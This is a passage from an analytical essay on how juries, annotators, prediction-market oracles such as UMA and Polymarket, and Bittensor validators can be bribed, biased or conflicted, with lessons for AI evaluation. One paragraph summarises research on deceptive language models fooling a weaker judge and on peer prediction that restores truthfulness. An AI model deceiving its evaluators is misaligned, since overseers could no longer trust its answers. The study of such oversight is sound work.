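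Appeals are supposed to make this unprofitable. Each new panel has one more than twice as many jurors as the last, so the panels have 3, 7, 15 and 31 members. A client who appeals every time forces the developer to buy majorities of 2, 4, 8 and 16. At 205 USDC per juror, buying all 30 costs about 6,150 USDC, three times what the developer could gain.

The prospect of an appeal should also make jurors less willing to take a bribe, because Accord pays everyone according to the final ruling. If the client wins on appeal, the two bribed jurors on the first panel lose 200 each, and the honest juror collects both penalties and the panel's whole fee, 415 in total. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

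If nobody appeals, the false verdict becomes final, the bought jurors earn 107 USDC each for agreeing with it, and the honest juror loses 200. The bought jurors need compensation only if an appeal overturns the verdict, so a developer who expects no appeal could promise to pay them only then and end up paying nothing.

The protection therefore depends on the loser appealing, and Schuh acknowledges that nothing in the design forces them to. The first appeal costs the client 75 USDC up front, including a refundable bond of 35, and all three appeals would require 545. That is reasonable for a chance to recover 2,000 if the client notices within 72 hours, has the money and trusts the next panel. The developer can also pay the client not to appeal. A client who expects an even chance of winning might settle for about 1,000. After also paying the jurors 410, the developer would still be 590 ahead.

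This is a more serious gap for AI oversight. A developer has good reason to appeal when a panel wrongly fails its model, but a wrong pass harms the model's future users, who may never hear that there was a vote. A laboratory that copied the appeal ladder would need to pay somebody to challenge favourable verdicts.

Sealed votes don't prevent bribery either. They stop jurors from reading or copying each other's votes, but a juror can privately give a briber the secret number, which proves what vote the hash contains. Kleros has considered letting other people challenge jurors before a special court for revealing their votes early. Lesaege and colleagues concede that automatic penalties would miss some methods, such as a program in which a juror agrees to forfeit money if they vote the other way.

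Drawing judges at random makes it harder to plan a bribe in advance, but the draw can still select someone with a bet on the case. In *Closing the Justice Gap in the Metaverse Age*, Ast, Kleros's chief executive, lists whether arbitrators may have a financial interest in a dispute among the unsettled questions.

### Larger panels and shared mistakes

Appeals might also improve accuracy, since a larger panel averages out more individual mistakes. The usual argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each of N jurors independently has a chance p of being right, and N is odd, a majority is right with probability

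P(N, p) = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k jurors are right.

Under the formula, larger panels are more accurate only when p, each judge's chance of being right, is above one half. At one half, a panel of any size is no better than a coin toss, and below that, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. The same formula approximates an attacker's chance of getting a majority on a drawn panel. Someone who owns 40% of the deposited collateral gets a majority in about 35% of three-person draws but only about 13% of 31-person draws.

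Adding jurors helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose the evidence is clear in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. If each juror is right 80% of the time in clear cases and 30% of the time in misleading ones, each is still right 70% of the time overall. The last row of the table shows how panels of such jurors would do.

| Each juror's accuracy | Panel of 3 | Panel of 31 |
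|---|---|---|
| 40%, independent | 35% | 13% |
| 55%, independent | 57% | 71% |
| 70%, independent | 78% | 99% |
| 70% overall, with shared mistakes | 76% | 80% |

Increasing the panel from 3 to 31 jurors almost eliminates error when jurors make mistakes independently, but when they share mistakes, accuracy rises four points and then levels off. This is because the large panel gets nearly all the clear cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. An appeal in a misleading case would probably confirm the mistake and take money from the jurors who had noticed it.

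Paying judges to agree can make their errors more alike. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* raises the problem of jurors who pool their work, with one person reading the evidence and the others copying the answer. This takes them less effort than if each juror read the evidence, but thirty-one votes could then reflect the judgment of only a few people. A shared outside interest has a similar effect, even when jurors read the evidence honestly and carefully.

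### The doge trial

Kleros tested its system with real money in 2018. People submitted pictures to a list of "doges", Shiba Inu dogs from an internet joke, and anyone could challenge a picture and send it to jurors. The organisers offered a prize to anyone who got a cat onto the list, to encourage attacks. According to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*, the prize began at 2 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and later rose to 50 ETH.

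Kleros' *Doges on Trial* reports that by late October, 49 addresses had deposited tokens and jurors had cast 905 votes. The jurors were unanimous in 155 of 189 voting sessions. That suggests most of the questions were easy, and a Schelling-point oracle should work best on easy questions. The pool was small, and in the median session one address held 32% of the deposited tokens.

Kleros also checked whether lazy jurors could profit by always voting "not doge", the answer given in about 70% of all votes. Its *Doges on Trial Part 3* calculates that this strategy would have lost about 49 more deposits than it won. Unanimous cases offered no penalties to collect, and the juror would have been wrong in many of the others. By Kleros's account, the trial also withstood attempts at P + epsilon bribery. These results are encouraging, but the jurors already owned the tokens and were taking part in a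 public test, so they may have been unusually keen for it to succeed.

The more awkward cases were pictures that could honestly be judged either way. A doge was also the chief magistrate of Venice, so a portrait of Doge Leonardo Loredan arguably belonged on the list. Kleros recognised that a juror who knew this might still vote "not doge", because the other jurors might not know it. Some submitters solved the problem by writing an explanation on the picture, so that each juror learned about the Venetian meaning and knew that the others had read about it too.

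Pictures of a dog and a cat together caused a different problem. The jurors' instructions asked only whether a picture contained a doge, so these pictures should have qualified, but the rules for the cat prize excluded them. Kleros found 11 such pictures, all of them challenged. Two got onto the list in early August, and jurors rejected the other nine, most of the later ones unanimously. Kleros interpreted this as a precedent forming, which makes verdicts easier to predict. But the jurors had settled on an answer that the written question did not support. The votes don't show whether they had changed their own minds or were voting the way they expected other jurors to vote.

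### Annotators who must agree to keep their jobs

People who label data for AI companies often work under a similar rule. Some earn a bonus for matching the majority of their colleagues. Others have to match the company's reference answers on certain questions, without being told which ones. Those who disagree too often may lose the bonus or the job.

OpenAI used agreement to choose the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues describe screening applicants partly by how often their labels matched the researchers', with a cutoff of about 75%. This test is good at finding people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but it also favours applicants who share the researchers' views on questions with no single right answer.

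Suppose an annotator spots a subtle mistake in a mathematical proof, and two colleagues grading the same proof each have a 70% chance of missing it. All three earn a $1 bonus for agreeing with the majority. The annotator has a 91% chance of being in the majority if they call the proof correct, but only a 51% chance if they report the mistake. Honesty therefore costs the annotator 40 cents on average, even though they are certain of being right and have no interest in any AI company.

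Reference answers protect this annotator if their author also found the mistake, but make matters worse if the author missed it, because colleagues who spot the mistake can't outvote a reference answer, however many of them there are. The author may also have an outside interest. A developer who writes the reference answers, for example, can teach a whole workforce to be lenient without asking anyone to lie.

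The closest experiment on the effect of such payments used coloured balls rather than AI data. In Hung and Plott's *Information Cascades* (2001), people took turns guessing which of two urns a ball came from, after seeing a private draw and hearing earlier guesses. They followed the earlier guesses more when rewarded for conforming, and revealed more about their private draws when rewarded for the group's majority being right. Private labels should reduce this effect, since annotators can't follow answers they haven't heard, but the annotator with the proof had not heard any either.

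Removing people who seem unreliable can also change a collective verdict. In the example described earlier, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the collective judgments of harm. That change doesn't show that the people removed were right.

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared financial and social incentives for online workers and found that workers were more accurate when their pay gave them a reason to consider how others would respond. This makes sense if most people can find the right answer with a little effort, because the majority answer is then usually right. The experiment is weaker evidence about specialist grading, where developers hire experts because most people would miss the problem.

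A developer could keep agreement checks for easy questions and look more closely when annotators disagree on hard ones. Annotators would have a reason to report a mistake in a disputed proof if they could send the proof to a mathematician and earn a bonus whenever the mathematician confirmed the mistake. This is the useful part of the appeal ladder, and it works only if the mathematician judges the proof without trying to guess what the first panel said.

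### Peer prediction

Economists have looked for ways to pay raters for information rather than conformity. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed paying raters according to how well their reports help predict what another rater will say. This approach, called peer prediction, does not require knowing the correct answer, and it pays little for an answer that everyone would have expected.

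Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) give a simple version in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. Two graders each label several answers, and some answers go to both. Their score is how often they agree on the same answer, minus how often their labels would match on different answers. Suppose half the answers are good and each grader is right 80% of the time. They agree on the same answer 68% of the time and on unrelated answers 50% of the time, so they score 18 percentage points. If both skip the work and pass everything, they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

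This removes the reward for always giving the popular answer, but it still rewards graders for agreeing on something other than quality. Suppose two graders own shares in the same developer, pass all of its answers and fail everyone else's. If that developer wrote half of the answers, their verdicts match every time on the same answer and half the time on unrelated ones, for a score of 50. The honest graders scored only 18, because the quality of an answer is harder to identify than the name of its developer. Hiding who wrote the answers would help, as long as the graders could not recognise the developer's style.

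The simple version also doesn't help an annotator whose colleagues keep missing the same kind of mistake. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) addressed that problem in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*. They asked people for an answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong. If 35% say no but people predict on average that only 17% will, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method selects it. Across their tests, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. It works only if the knowledgeable minority understands the majority's mistake and people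 predict honestly. Someone with a bet on "yes" could overstate how many "no" votes they expect, which would make "no" look less surprising.

A payment scheme that encourages honesty on average can also fail if annotators lose their jobs for scoring below a threshold, because they then care about clearing the threshold rather than about their average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) design payments under which honest reporting gives the best chance of clearing any threshold. Their guarantee covers yes-or-no questions and requires some assumptions about how the raters' observations are related.

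Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to the output of language models. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues score a written judgment, such as a review of a scientific paper, by how much it helps a language model predict another review of the same paper. Rewording or lengthening a review could inflate the grade GPT-4o gave it but had less effect on this score.

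*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to check models that are much more capable than their judge. The judge tries to predict one model's answer with and without seeing another's, and the model whose answer helped gets the reward, so the judge doesn't have to decide which answer is true. An ordinary language-model judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size. The researchers also used these rewards, with a judge of only 135 million parameters, to restore most of the truthfulness of an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to be untruthful.

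Peer prediction is promising for tasks that people can't check, because it requires less of the judge. But the models need to have learned the truth without also learning the same falsehoods. If several models were trained on labels from raters with the same outside interest, one model's biased answer would help predict the others' answers, so peer prediction would reward it.

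## Stake-weighted voting: the price of a verdict and the Polymarket record

A random draw keeps jurors from knowing in advance which cases they will judge. Stake-weighted voting instead lets anyone who has staked tokens vote in every dispute, and a vote backed by 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one backed by 100.

Weighting determines who has power over the verdict, and it often appears alongside pay for agreement, which determines who earns money from the verdict. A shareholders' meeting uses only weighting. UMA, the oracle that settles disputed Polymarket bets, uses both for disputes. When voters decide on changes to UMA itself, it doesn't penalise those in the minority. According to UMA's *FAQs*, this lets people vote for what they personally want.

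Weighting votes by tokens and taking tokens from voters on the losing side can make small voters follow a large one. Suppose one person holds 70% of the tokens and that is enough to win. The other voters can't change any verdict, but they lose tokens whenever they disagree with the large holder. They do best by voting the way they expect that person to vote, even when they are sure the answer is false.

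The combination dates back to the first blockchain prediction markets. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) describes two designs from 2014. Truthcoin settled bets by a vote with penalties, while a Princeton design left the decision to trusted arbiters.

### What a share of the tokens buys

In UMA's system, an answer wins when holders of 65% of all staked tokens vote for it. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes its current voting system, adds that at least 5 million tokens must take part. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next two-day round, and after four delays voters may delete the question. UMA once accepted a simple majority but raised the threshold so that a divided vote would not settle a dispute.

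The higher threshold makes it harder to force through a false verdict but easier to block a true one. Anyone with more than 35% of the staked tokens can stop the other voters from reaching 65% together. The table compares this with a panel of three that decides by majority, where each seat is filled at random and a person's chance of filling it equals their share of the tokens.

| Share of tokens | Power in a vote with a 65% threshold | Chance of controlling a panel of three |
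|---|---|---|
| 10% | Can neither decide nor block | 2.8% |
| 30% | Can neither decide nor block | 21.6% |
| 40% | Can block | 35.2% |
| 70% | Decides every time | 78.4% |

Someone with 30% of the tokens has 30% of every weighted vote and always needs allies with another 35%. On the drawn panel, the same person gets two or three seats with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%, and then needs no allies. In 34.3% of cases the person gets no seat. The draw therefore gives a moderately wealthy bettor occasional control, which is useful if the bettor can wait for the right case, while weighting gives steady influence that is easier to combine with other people's.

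The table assumes that everyone votes. If holders of 20% of the staked tokens don't vote, the winning answer still needs 65% of all staked tokens, which is 81% of the votes cast. Holders of just over 15% of all staked tokens can then block it.

### How much must be at risk

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, give a condition under which buying a false verdict doesn't pay. Let W be the value of the tokens that voters put at risk in a dispute, α the share of them needed to win, and π the most that anyone could gain from a false verdict. The dispute is secure if

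α × W ≥ π.

Suppose voters put $10 million of tokens at risk and an answer needs 65% to win. A coalition that wants a false verdict must commit at least $6.5 million. Assume it would lose all of those tokens. If the verdict would earn it $5 million, the attack costs it $1.5 million. If the verdict would earn it $8 million, it comes out $1.5 million ahead. To make the $8 million attack unprofitable, voters would have to put at least $8 million / 0.65, or about $12.3 million, at risk.

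Here π covers the whole coalition's potential gain, so it doesn't matter whether the voters placed the bets themselves or a bettor is paying them. This is an advantage over rules based only on each voter's own holdings.

But the condition works only if the attackers lose their tokens, which requires somebody to establish that the verdict was false. In the design that Liu and colleagues propose, anyone can post a bond after the vote and appeal to a trusted second reviewer. The reviewer can't reverse the verdict, but can take the tokens behind it and use them to compensate the people it harmed. The proof assumes that somebody appeals every false verdict and that the reviewer is always right. A laboratory that used this design to decide whether an attack on its model had succeeded would still need an expert who could judge the attack correctly and had no interest in the result.

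Applying the condition also requires a figure for π. News reports usually give a contract's trading volume, which is as poor a guide here as it was for the Arena contracts. If a share that pays $1 changes hands 20 times at 50 cents, it adds $10 to the volume, but only $1 depends on the verdict. Liu and colleagues use open interest, the total value of the positions still open. This is an upper limit on π, since attackers rarely own every share on the winning side and must pay something for those they do own.

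They compared open interest with the tokens available to UMA's voters in 3,029 Polymarket disputes from before June 2026. In 24 of them, or 0.8%, the condition required more tokens than voters had staked in total. The other 99.2% had enough in principle, but the calculation assumes that disputes happen one at a time and that attackers lose everything they commit, and neither assumption is true of UMA.

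Voters also need a large enough reward to make reading the evidence worthwhile. Liu and colleagues simulated this with average reading costs of between 20 cents and $4 per voter. Even at the highest cost, a total reward of about $480 was enough for 99% of the disputes that had enough tokens behind them. That is less than the $750 bond a challenger usually posts, partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the tokens required. A verdict can therefore be too expensive to buy and still rest on one person's reading of the evidence, and larger deposits do not prevent honest mistakes.

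### The same tokens behind several disputes

Suppose the same $10 million of tokens backs two disputes at once, and a false verdict in each is worth $4 million. Each dispute passes the test on its own, because a coalition would risk $6.5 million of tokens to gain $4 million. But testing them separately counts the same tokens twice. The coalition can vote falsely in both disputes, gaining $8 million, and can lose its $6.5 million only once, which leaves a profit of $1.5 million.

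Liu and colleagues prevent this by giving each voter a running total. Dispute j requires tokens worth πⱼ/αⱼ. The voter takes on a part of that requirement equal to his or her share of the tokens committed to the dispute, and the parts must add up to no more than the voter owns:

Σ (πⱼ/αⱼ) × (wᵢⱼ/Wⱼ) ≤ σᵢ,

where wᵢⱼ is what voter i commits to dispute j, Wⱼ is what all voters commit to it, and σᵢ is the value of voter i's tokens. In their example, one voter with $1 of tokens could back either of two disputes that each require 60 cents. Backing both would take $1.20, so one of them has to wait.

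In the $10 million example, each dispute requires about $6.15 million and the two together require $12.3 million, so the system should settle only one at a time.

UMA applies no such limit. A voter's full balance counts in every dispute in a round. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket contracts had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May. That averages about 17 per two-day voting round. Most were probably small, but a group that could win one vote could win several in the same round with the same tokens.

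### What UMA actually takes from a voter

UMA takes 0.1% of a voter's staked tokens for each wrong or missed vote and shares them among the voters who matched the result. Someone with $100,000 of staked tokens loses $100 each time. According to UMA's FAQs, staked tokens return about 17% a year. Holders earn most of that however they vote, so the staking rewards make up for one wrong vote in about two days.

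A false vote incurs that penalty only if it fails, because UMA counts a vote as wrong only when it differs from the result. In the earlier example, the coalition holds $6.5 million of the $10 million staked and pushes through a false verdict, while the honest holders of the other $3.5 million vote against it.

| What voters lose | Effect on the coalition |
|---|---|
| All tokens behind a verdict that a reviewer finds false | Loses $6.5 million |
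| 0.1% of the tokens behind a verdict that a reviewer finds false | Loses $6,500 |
| 0.1% of the tokens that missed the result, as in UMA | Gains $3,500 |

UMA's FAQs describe these penalties as small and say the real security comes from the value of the token, which would probably collapse if voters corrupted a result. The *Voting* guide sets a seven-day wait before voters can withdraw their tokens, so an attacker would still be holding them when the price fell.

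The risk of a fall in the token's price could deter someone who needs most of the tokens to win. It's a much weaker deterrent to a smaller voter whose support completes a majority. Suppose this voter holds $200,000 of tokens and would gain $50,000 from a false verdict. The voter would lose money only if the verdict cut the token's price by more than a quarter. One dubious ruling on a minor contract is unlikely to do that, and the voter could also bet against the token elsewhere. Any fall would also hurt honest holders, while only those who had bet on the false answer would gain. As Liu and colleagues point out, the loss isn't tied to what the attackers gained, and none of it compensates the bettors they harmed.

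UMA's FAQs also overstate the number of tokens an attacker needs. They put it at 65% of all UMA tokens, but the rule requires 65% of staked tokens. If holders have staked half the supply, a coalition of existing voters needs only 32.5% of all tokens.

The small penalty also gives voters little reason to study a case. Liu and colleagues value five minutes of reading at about $1, which is more than a voter with less than $1,000 of tokens would lose by getting the answer wrong. Such a voter still has to vote, because missing a vote costs the same 0.1%, and the easiest way to do so is to follow the discussion on UMA's Discord server. UMA seals the ballots so that voters can't copy each other, but it also gives them a channel to share evidence and reasons before they vote.

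### Who votes on Polymarket's disputes

Polymarket gave UMA the job of settling disputes in 2022. Chepkova explains that handing disputes to outside tokenholders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralized offshore system beyond the reach of the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Kalshi, which the commission regulates, settles disputes itself. The legal argument gave Polymarket a reason to keep its own staff from deciding disputes, but its customers could still take part in the decisions.

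In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of blockchain data that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial interest in the outcome. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes.

The first figure shows how many voters could easily place a bet, not how many had bet on a case they judged. Someone who bets only on football and votes on a ceasefire has a Polymarket account but no conflict of interest. The second figure counts disputes, although some people have reposted it as one in five voters. The difference can be large. If 50 people vote in each of 100 disputes, and 20 of those disputes each include one voter with a bet on the outcome, then 20% of the disputes have an interested voter but only 0.4% of the votes come from one.

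Both figures could be too low, because the data don't directly link voters to bets they place from a separate wallet and wouldn't show a bet on the same event at Kalshi. On the other hand, a dispute counts as having an interested voter even if that voter has very few tokens or only a few dollars at risk. Measuring how much these interests matter would require the interested voters' share of voting power and the size of each bet. *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026), a newsletter that summarises the Journal's findings, reports more than 300 disputes with an interested voter, so the Journal seems to have covered about 1,500 disputes.

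### Why a matching vote isn't proof

An honest voter could side with his or her own bet, even though doing so may look dishonest. Someone who first reads the rules and concludes that the answer is Yes then has a reason both to buy Yes and to vote Yes.

Many disputes are also easy. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026, and in 54% of them the voters decided that someone had proposed an answer too early. A person who bets on the obvious answer and then votes for it has an outside interest, but would have voted the same way without the bet.

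Even a group of voters who always sided with their bets could be honest. Someone who changes their mind after reading the evidence can sell the bet before voting, and would then no longer count as an interested voter.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at when people placed their bets. Suppose a group of voters bought Yes months before the event that led to the dispute, when nobody could have had an opinion about it. If 80% of them vote Yes, compared with 40% of voters without bets, the bets have probably affected their votes. The Journal's figures above don't include this comparison. The comparison would be imperfect because people who buy Yes early may differ from other voters in other ways.

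Voters can also bet after they vote. A large holder who has cast a sealed vote for Yes knows something about the result that other traders don't, and can buy more Yes shares before the votes become public. A holder who does this profits from the power to decide the result, even if the vote was honest.

### The Ukraine minerals contract

The best-known case began in March 2025 with a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments had negotiated for weeks without reaching an agreement. Someone still proposed Yes as the answer, and a challenger disputed it.

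UMA's voters could have ruled that the proposal came too early, which would have suited this situation. They ruled for Yes instead, and the contract paid everyone who had bet on a deal. Ukraine and the United States did not sign one until April 30, a month after the deadline.

According to reports at the time, one large holder cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket told users that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules. It called the situation unprecedented and promised to build better monitoring with UMA, but it refused to refund the losing bettors because, in its view, the market had not failed.

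Liu and colleagues use the case to show that public evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Because anyone could check that there was no deal, the case is stronger evidence against the voting system than a dispute over unclear wording, where it may be impossible to say that the voters were wrong.

One holder's quarter of the votes could not have settled the matter alone, because it fell well short of the simple majority that UMA once required, let alone 65%. Other voters must also have supported Yes. They may have had bets of their own, misread the rules, or expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty, but the voting records don't show which. The records also can't prove that the large holder had bet on Yes, since a voter can place bets from a separate wallet. The case is therefore clearer evidence of a false verdict and concentrated voting power than of a conflict of interest.

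Traders had exchanged about $7 million on the contract, but less than that depended on the verdict. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, voters cast about 20 million in total, and 65% of that is 13 million. At $1 a token, those 13 million tokens would have been worth more than the entire trading volume. If the voters had stood to lose their tokens, the vote would have comfortably met the condition that Liu and colleagues propose.

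Under UMA's rules, the large holder would have lost about 5,000 of the 5 million tokens by voting with the minority, and none if it won. UMA's tokens were enough to protect a contract of that size, but nobody had the power to take them away after a false verdict.

### A suit and a bitcoin sale

A second dispute, in the summer of 2025, was over the meaning of the question rather than the facts. A contract asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and he appeared in a dark jacket that some commentators called a suit. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the first proposed answer was Yes, and the final answer, nine days and several disputes later, was No. UMA's voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit.

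The contract had $242 million in trading volume, while all of UMA's tokens together were worth about $95 million, but trading volume is a poor measure of what an attacker could have gained. Over 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the contract should have been settled. By then the event was over, and people were betting on what the voters would decide. A dispute can therefore create outside interests that did not exist when it began.

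The third case is a contract on whether Strategy, the software company formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any of its large bitcoin holdings by May 31, 2026. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale only on June 1. One trader had put $19,610 on Yes and stood to receive about $200,000.

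Polymarket told voters that confirmation from outside the contract's period did not count. It had no power to overrule them, but a public statement from the platform can influence the verdict by giving voters an obvious answer to agree on, and UMA pays them for agreeing. The verdict was No. In July 2026, traders sued Polymarket over it, Decrypt reported.

Disputes over wording are common. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace. In another, UMA's voters had to decide whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that 87% ruled that it did. They may have agreed because most of them found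 that answer right or because most expected it to win.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) doubts that voters will usually settle on the fair answer in such cases, because the dispute is often about what counts as fair. Liu and colleagues leave ambiguous contracts out of their guarantee for a similar reason. When a contract has no correct answer, no vote on it can be punished as false, however many tokens the voters have at risk. The same would be true of many verdicts on AI, such as whether a half-useful answer about a dangerous chemical means a safeguard has failed.

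### What UMA and its voters say in defence

In 2024, UMA's voters ruled that the available evidence did not suggest that Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in launching a cryptocurrency token. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the question was ambiguous, and that the voters had acted honestly and chosen the least bad answer. He may be right, but outsiders don't have to rely on his word in disputes where they can identify the voters with an interest in the outcome, because they can remove those votes and count again.

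Whether removing interested voters changes the result depends on the rule for counting. Suppose Yes wins with 70% of the staked tokens against 30%, and interested voters hold 20 of those 70 points. Without them, Yes leads 50 to 30, which is 62.5% of the remaining tokens, so the vote would have moved to another round. A recount also misses any bets the researchers failed to find, and it can't measure how interested voters influenced the others, either by arguing on Discord or because smaller voters expected them to win.

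Polymarket points to slashing as a safeguard. A penalty of 0.1% of a voter's tokens is reasonable protection against carelessness by large holders who vote often, but it does little to deter a voter who has bet on the result. A voter with $100,000 of tokens who could gain $10,000 from a bet needs only about a 1% chance of changing the result to make up for the $100 penalty.

A third defence comes from a voter known as Scout, who belonged to a committee that votes on behalf of people who pool their tokens. The pool, UMA.rocks, removed Scout after allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but told The Wall Street Journal that he regularly voted on contracts he had bet on. He argued that the alternative to voters with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest", because people without a bet don't bother to study the case.

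The low penalty makes his complaint about effort plausible, since many small voters would lose less from a wrong answer than their time is worth, but it doesn't show that bettors make better judges. A bettor gains from finding the truth before buying, but afterwards gains from getting the purchased answer accepted, whether or not it's true. UMA could also get more careful work from disinterested voters by paying them for it, which cost less than the bond from a single dispute in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. This doesn't settle whether to exclude people who know a case well because they have bet on it.

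Some accusations against bettors have not held up. Sources told DL News that two well-known traders had coordinated to influence disputes, but both denied it and accused other groups of doing the same.

### What has changed since 2025

In August 2025, UMA's tokenholders restricted who may propose answers to Polymarket's contracts. The 37 addresses on the first list belonged to people with a record of accurate proposals and to staff of Polymarket and the foundation behind UMA. Anyone can still challenge a proposal.

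This change addresses the most common problem, premature answers, and it might have prevented the first step in the Ukraine case. It does nothing about voters with a stake in the outcome, because the list restricts who can propose answers, not who can judge disputes. It also gives more influence to a small group who may have bets themselves. The number of disputes kept growing in 2026, but so did trading on Polymarket, so we can't tell from the totals whether the restriction worked.

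As of early December 2026, UMA's tokenholders still had the final say on Polymarket's disputed contracts, with votes weighted by tokens and no outside review of whether the majority was right. On December 6, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* described a contract about activity in wallets attributed to bitcoin's anonymous creator. The contract had reached the last stage after challengers disputed two proposed answers. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process messy in March and said improvements were coming.

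### Scoring AI models on Bittensor

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, applies stake-weighted voting to the output of AI systems. In each of its competitions, called subnets, participants called miners supply work such as answers from a language model, and validators score it. The scores determine how the network divides newly issued tokens among the miners. Many validators score with software, but people choose that software and can change it.

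Each validator's score counts in proportion to the tokens staked behind it. To limit favouritism, the network caps the scores for each miner at the highest level that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded, then takes the average, weighted by stake. It also pays validators less when their scores differ from the others', so it combines stake weighting with pay for agreement, as UMA does.

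A validator may have an interest in the result because the same person can run a miner under another name. Suppose validator A secretly owns a miner that deserves a score of about 0.25. A scores it 0.9, while B scores it 0.3 and C scores it 0.2.

| Stake of A, B and C | Highest score allowed | Miner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 55%, 25%, 20% | 0.9 | 0.61 |

A's attempt mostly fails with 40% of the stake, but with 55%, A can give the miner any score and the limit no longer has an effect. Two validators who together hold more than half the stake could do the same by favouring each other's miners.

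In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Lui and Sun studied blockchain data from the 64 subnets then active. They found that stake and rewards were highly concentrated, and that rewards depended much more on stake than on the quality of the work. This means that in many subnets a few participants have enough power to favour their own miners. The study doesn't prove that validators do this, because the data don't show who owns which account.

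A validator can also profit without such power. If A had honestly given the miner 0.25, the miner's average would have been about 0.24. Giving it 0.3 instead raises the average by 16%, to 0.275. The score looks normal because B gave the same one, so no one would think to challenge it. Polymarket's bettors need to win a particular dispute, usually in public, but A can collect this small advantage about 20 times a day because Bittensor's subnets recalculate payments about every 72 minutes.

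## Recusal, disclosure and keeping interested judges out

Recusal takes away an interested judge's vote, unlike stake-weighted voting, which lets that judge buy more influence over the verdict. For recusal to work, organisers have to define what counts as an interest, find out who has one, decide when it disqualifies a judge and replace any judge who leaves. American federal courts, machine-learning conferences and the European Union's panel of AI experts have each handled these steps differently.

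### What counts as an interest

Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, one of the strictest recusal rules, requires federal judges in the United States to step aside whenever someone could reasonably question their impartiality. They must also step aside if they, their spouse or a minor child living with them owns part of a company in the case, "however small" the holding, so a single share disqualifies a judge even if the verdict could not affect its price.

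The rule makes an exception for mutual funds that the judge doesn't manage. Many AI evaluators would need the same exception, because ordinary index funds own shares in the largest technology companies. But an evaluator with $500,000 in a fund that has put 5% of its money into one developer still has $25,000 invested in that developer.

The EU's scientific panel has 60 members, who advise the office that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applicants fill in a form, attached to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), covering their jobs, consultancy and research funding over the past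 five years. They must also declare any current investment of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work, and any relevant interests of their parents, spouse and children.

The size of an investment doesn't reliably show how much its owner could gain from a verdict. An expert with €500,000 of shares in a developer gains €5,000 if a favourable opinion raises the price by 1%. An expert who spends €9,000 on betting contracts at 8 cents each receives €112,500 if the opinion makes the bet come true. The form's question about investments wouldn't clearly cover the bet, because a betting contract is not a share in a company. The final question, about anything else that could undermine the applicant's independence, should cover the bet, but only if the applicant thinks to mention it. It would be better to ask how much each possible verdict would be worth to the applicant.

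NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, defines conflicts of interest mainly by relationships. Authors and reviewers list their recent employers and close collaborators on OpenReview, the website that manages the reviews, and software avoids assigning reviewers papers by people connected to them. The conference does not treat submitting a paper as a conflict for reviewers, although many have papers competing for acceptance.

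### Who decides, and who replaces the judge

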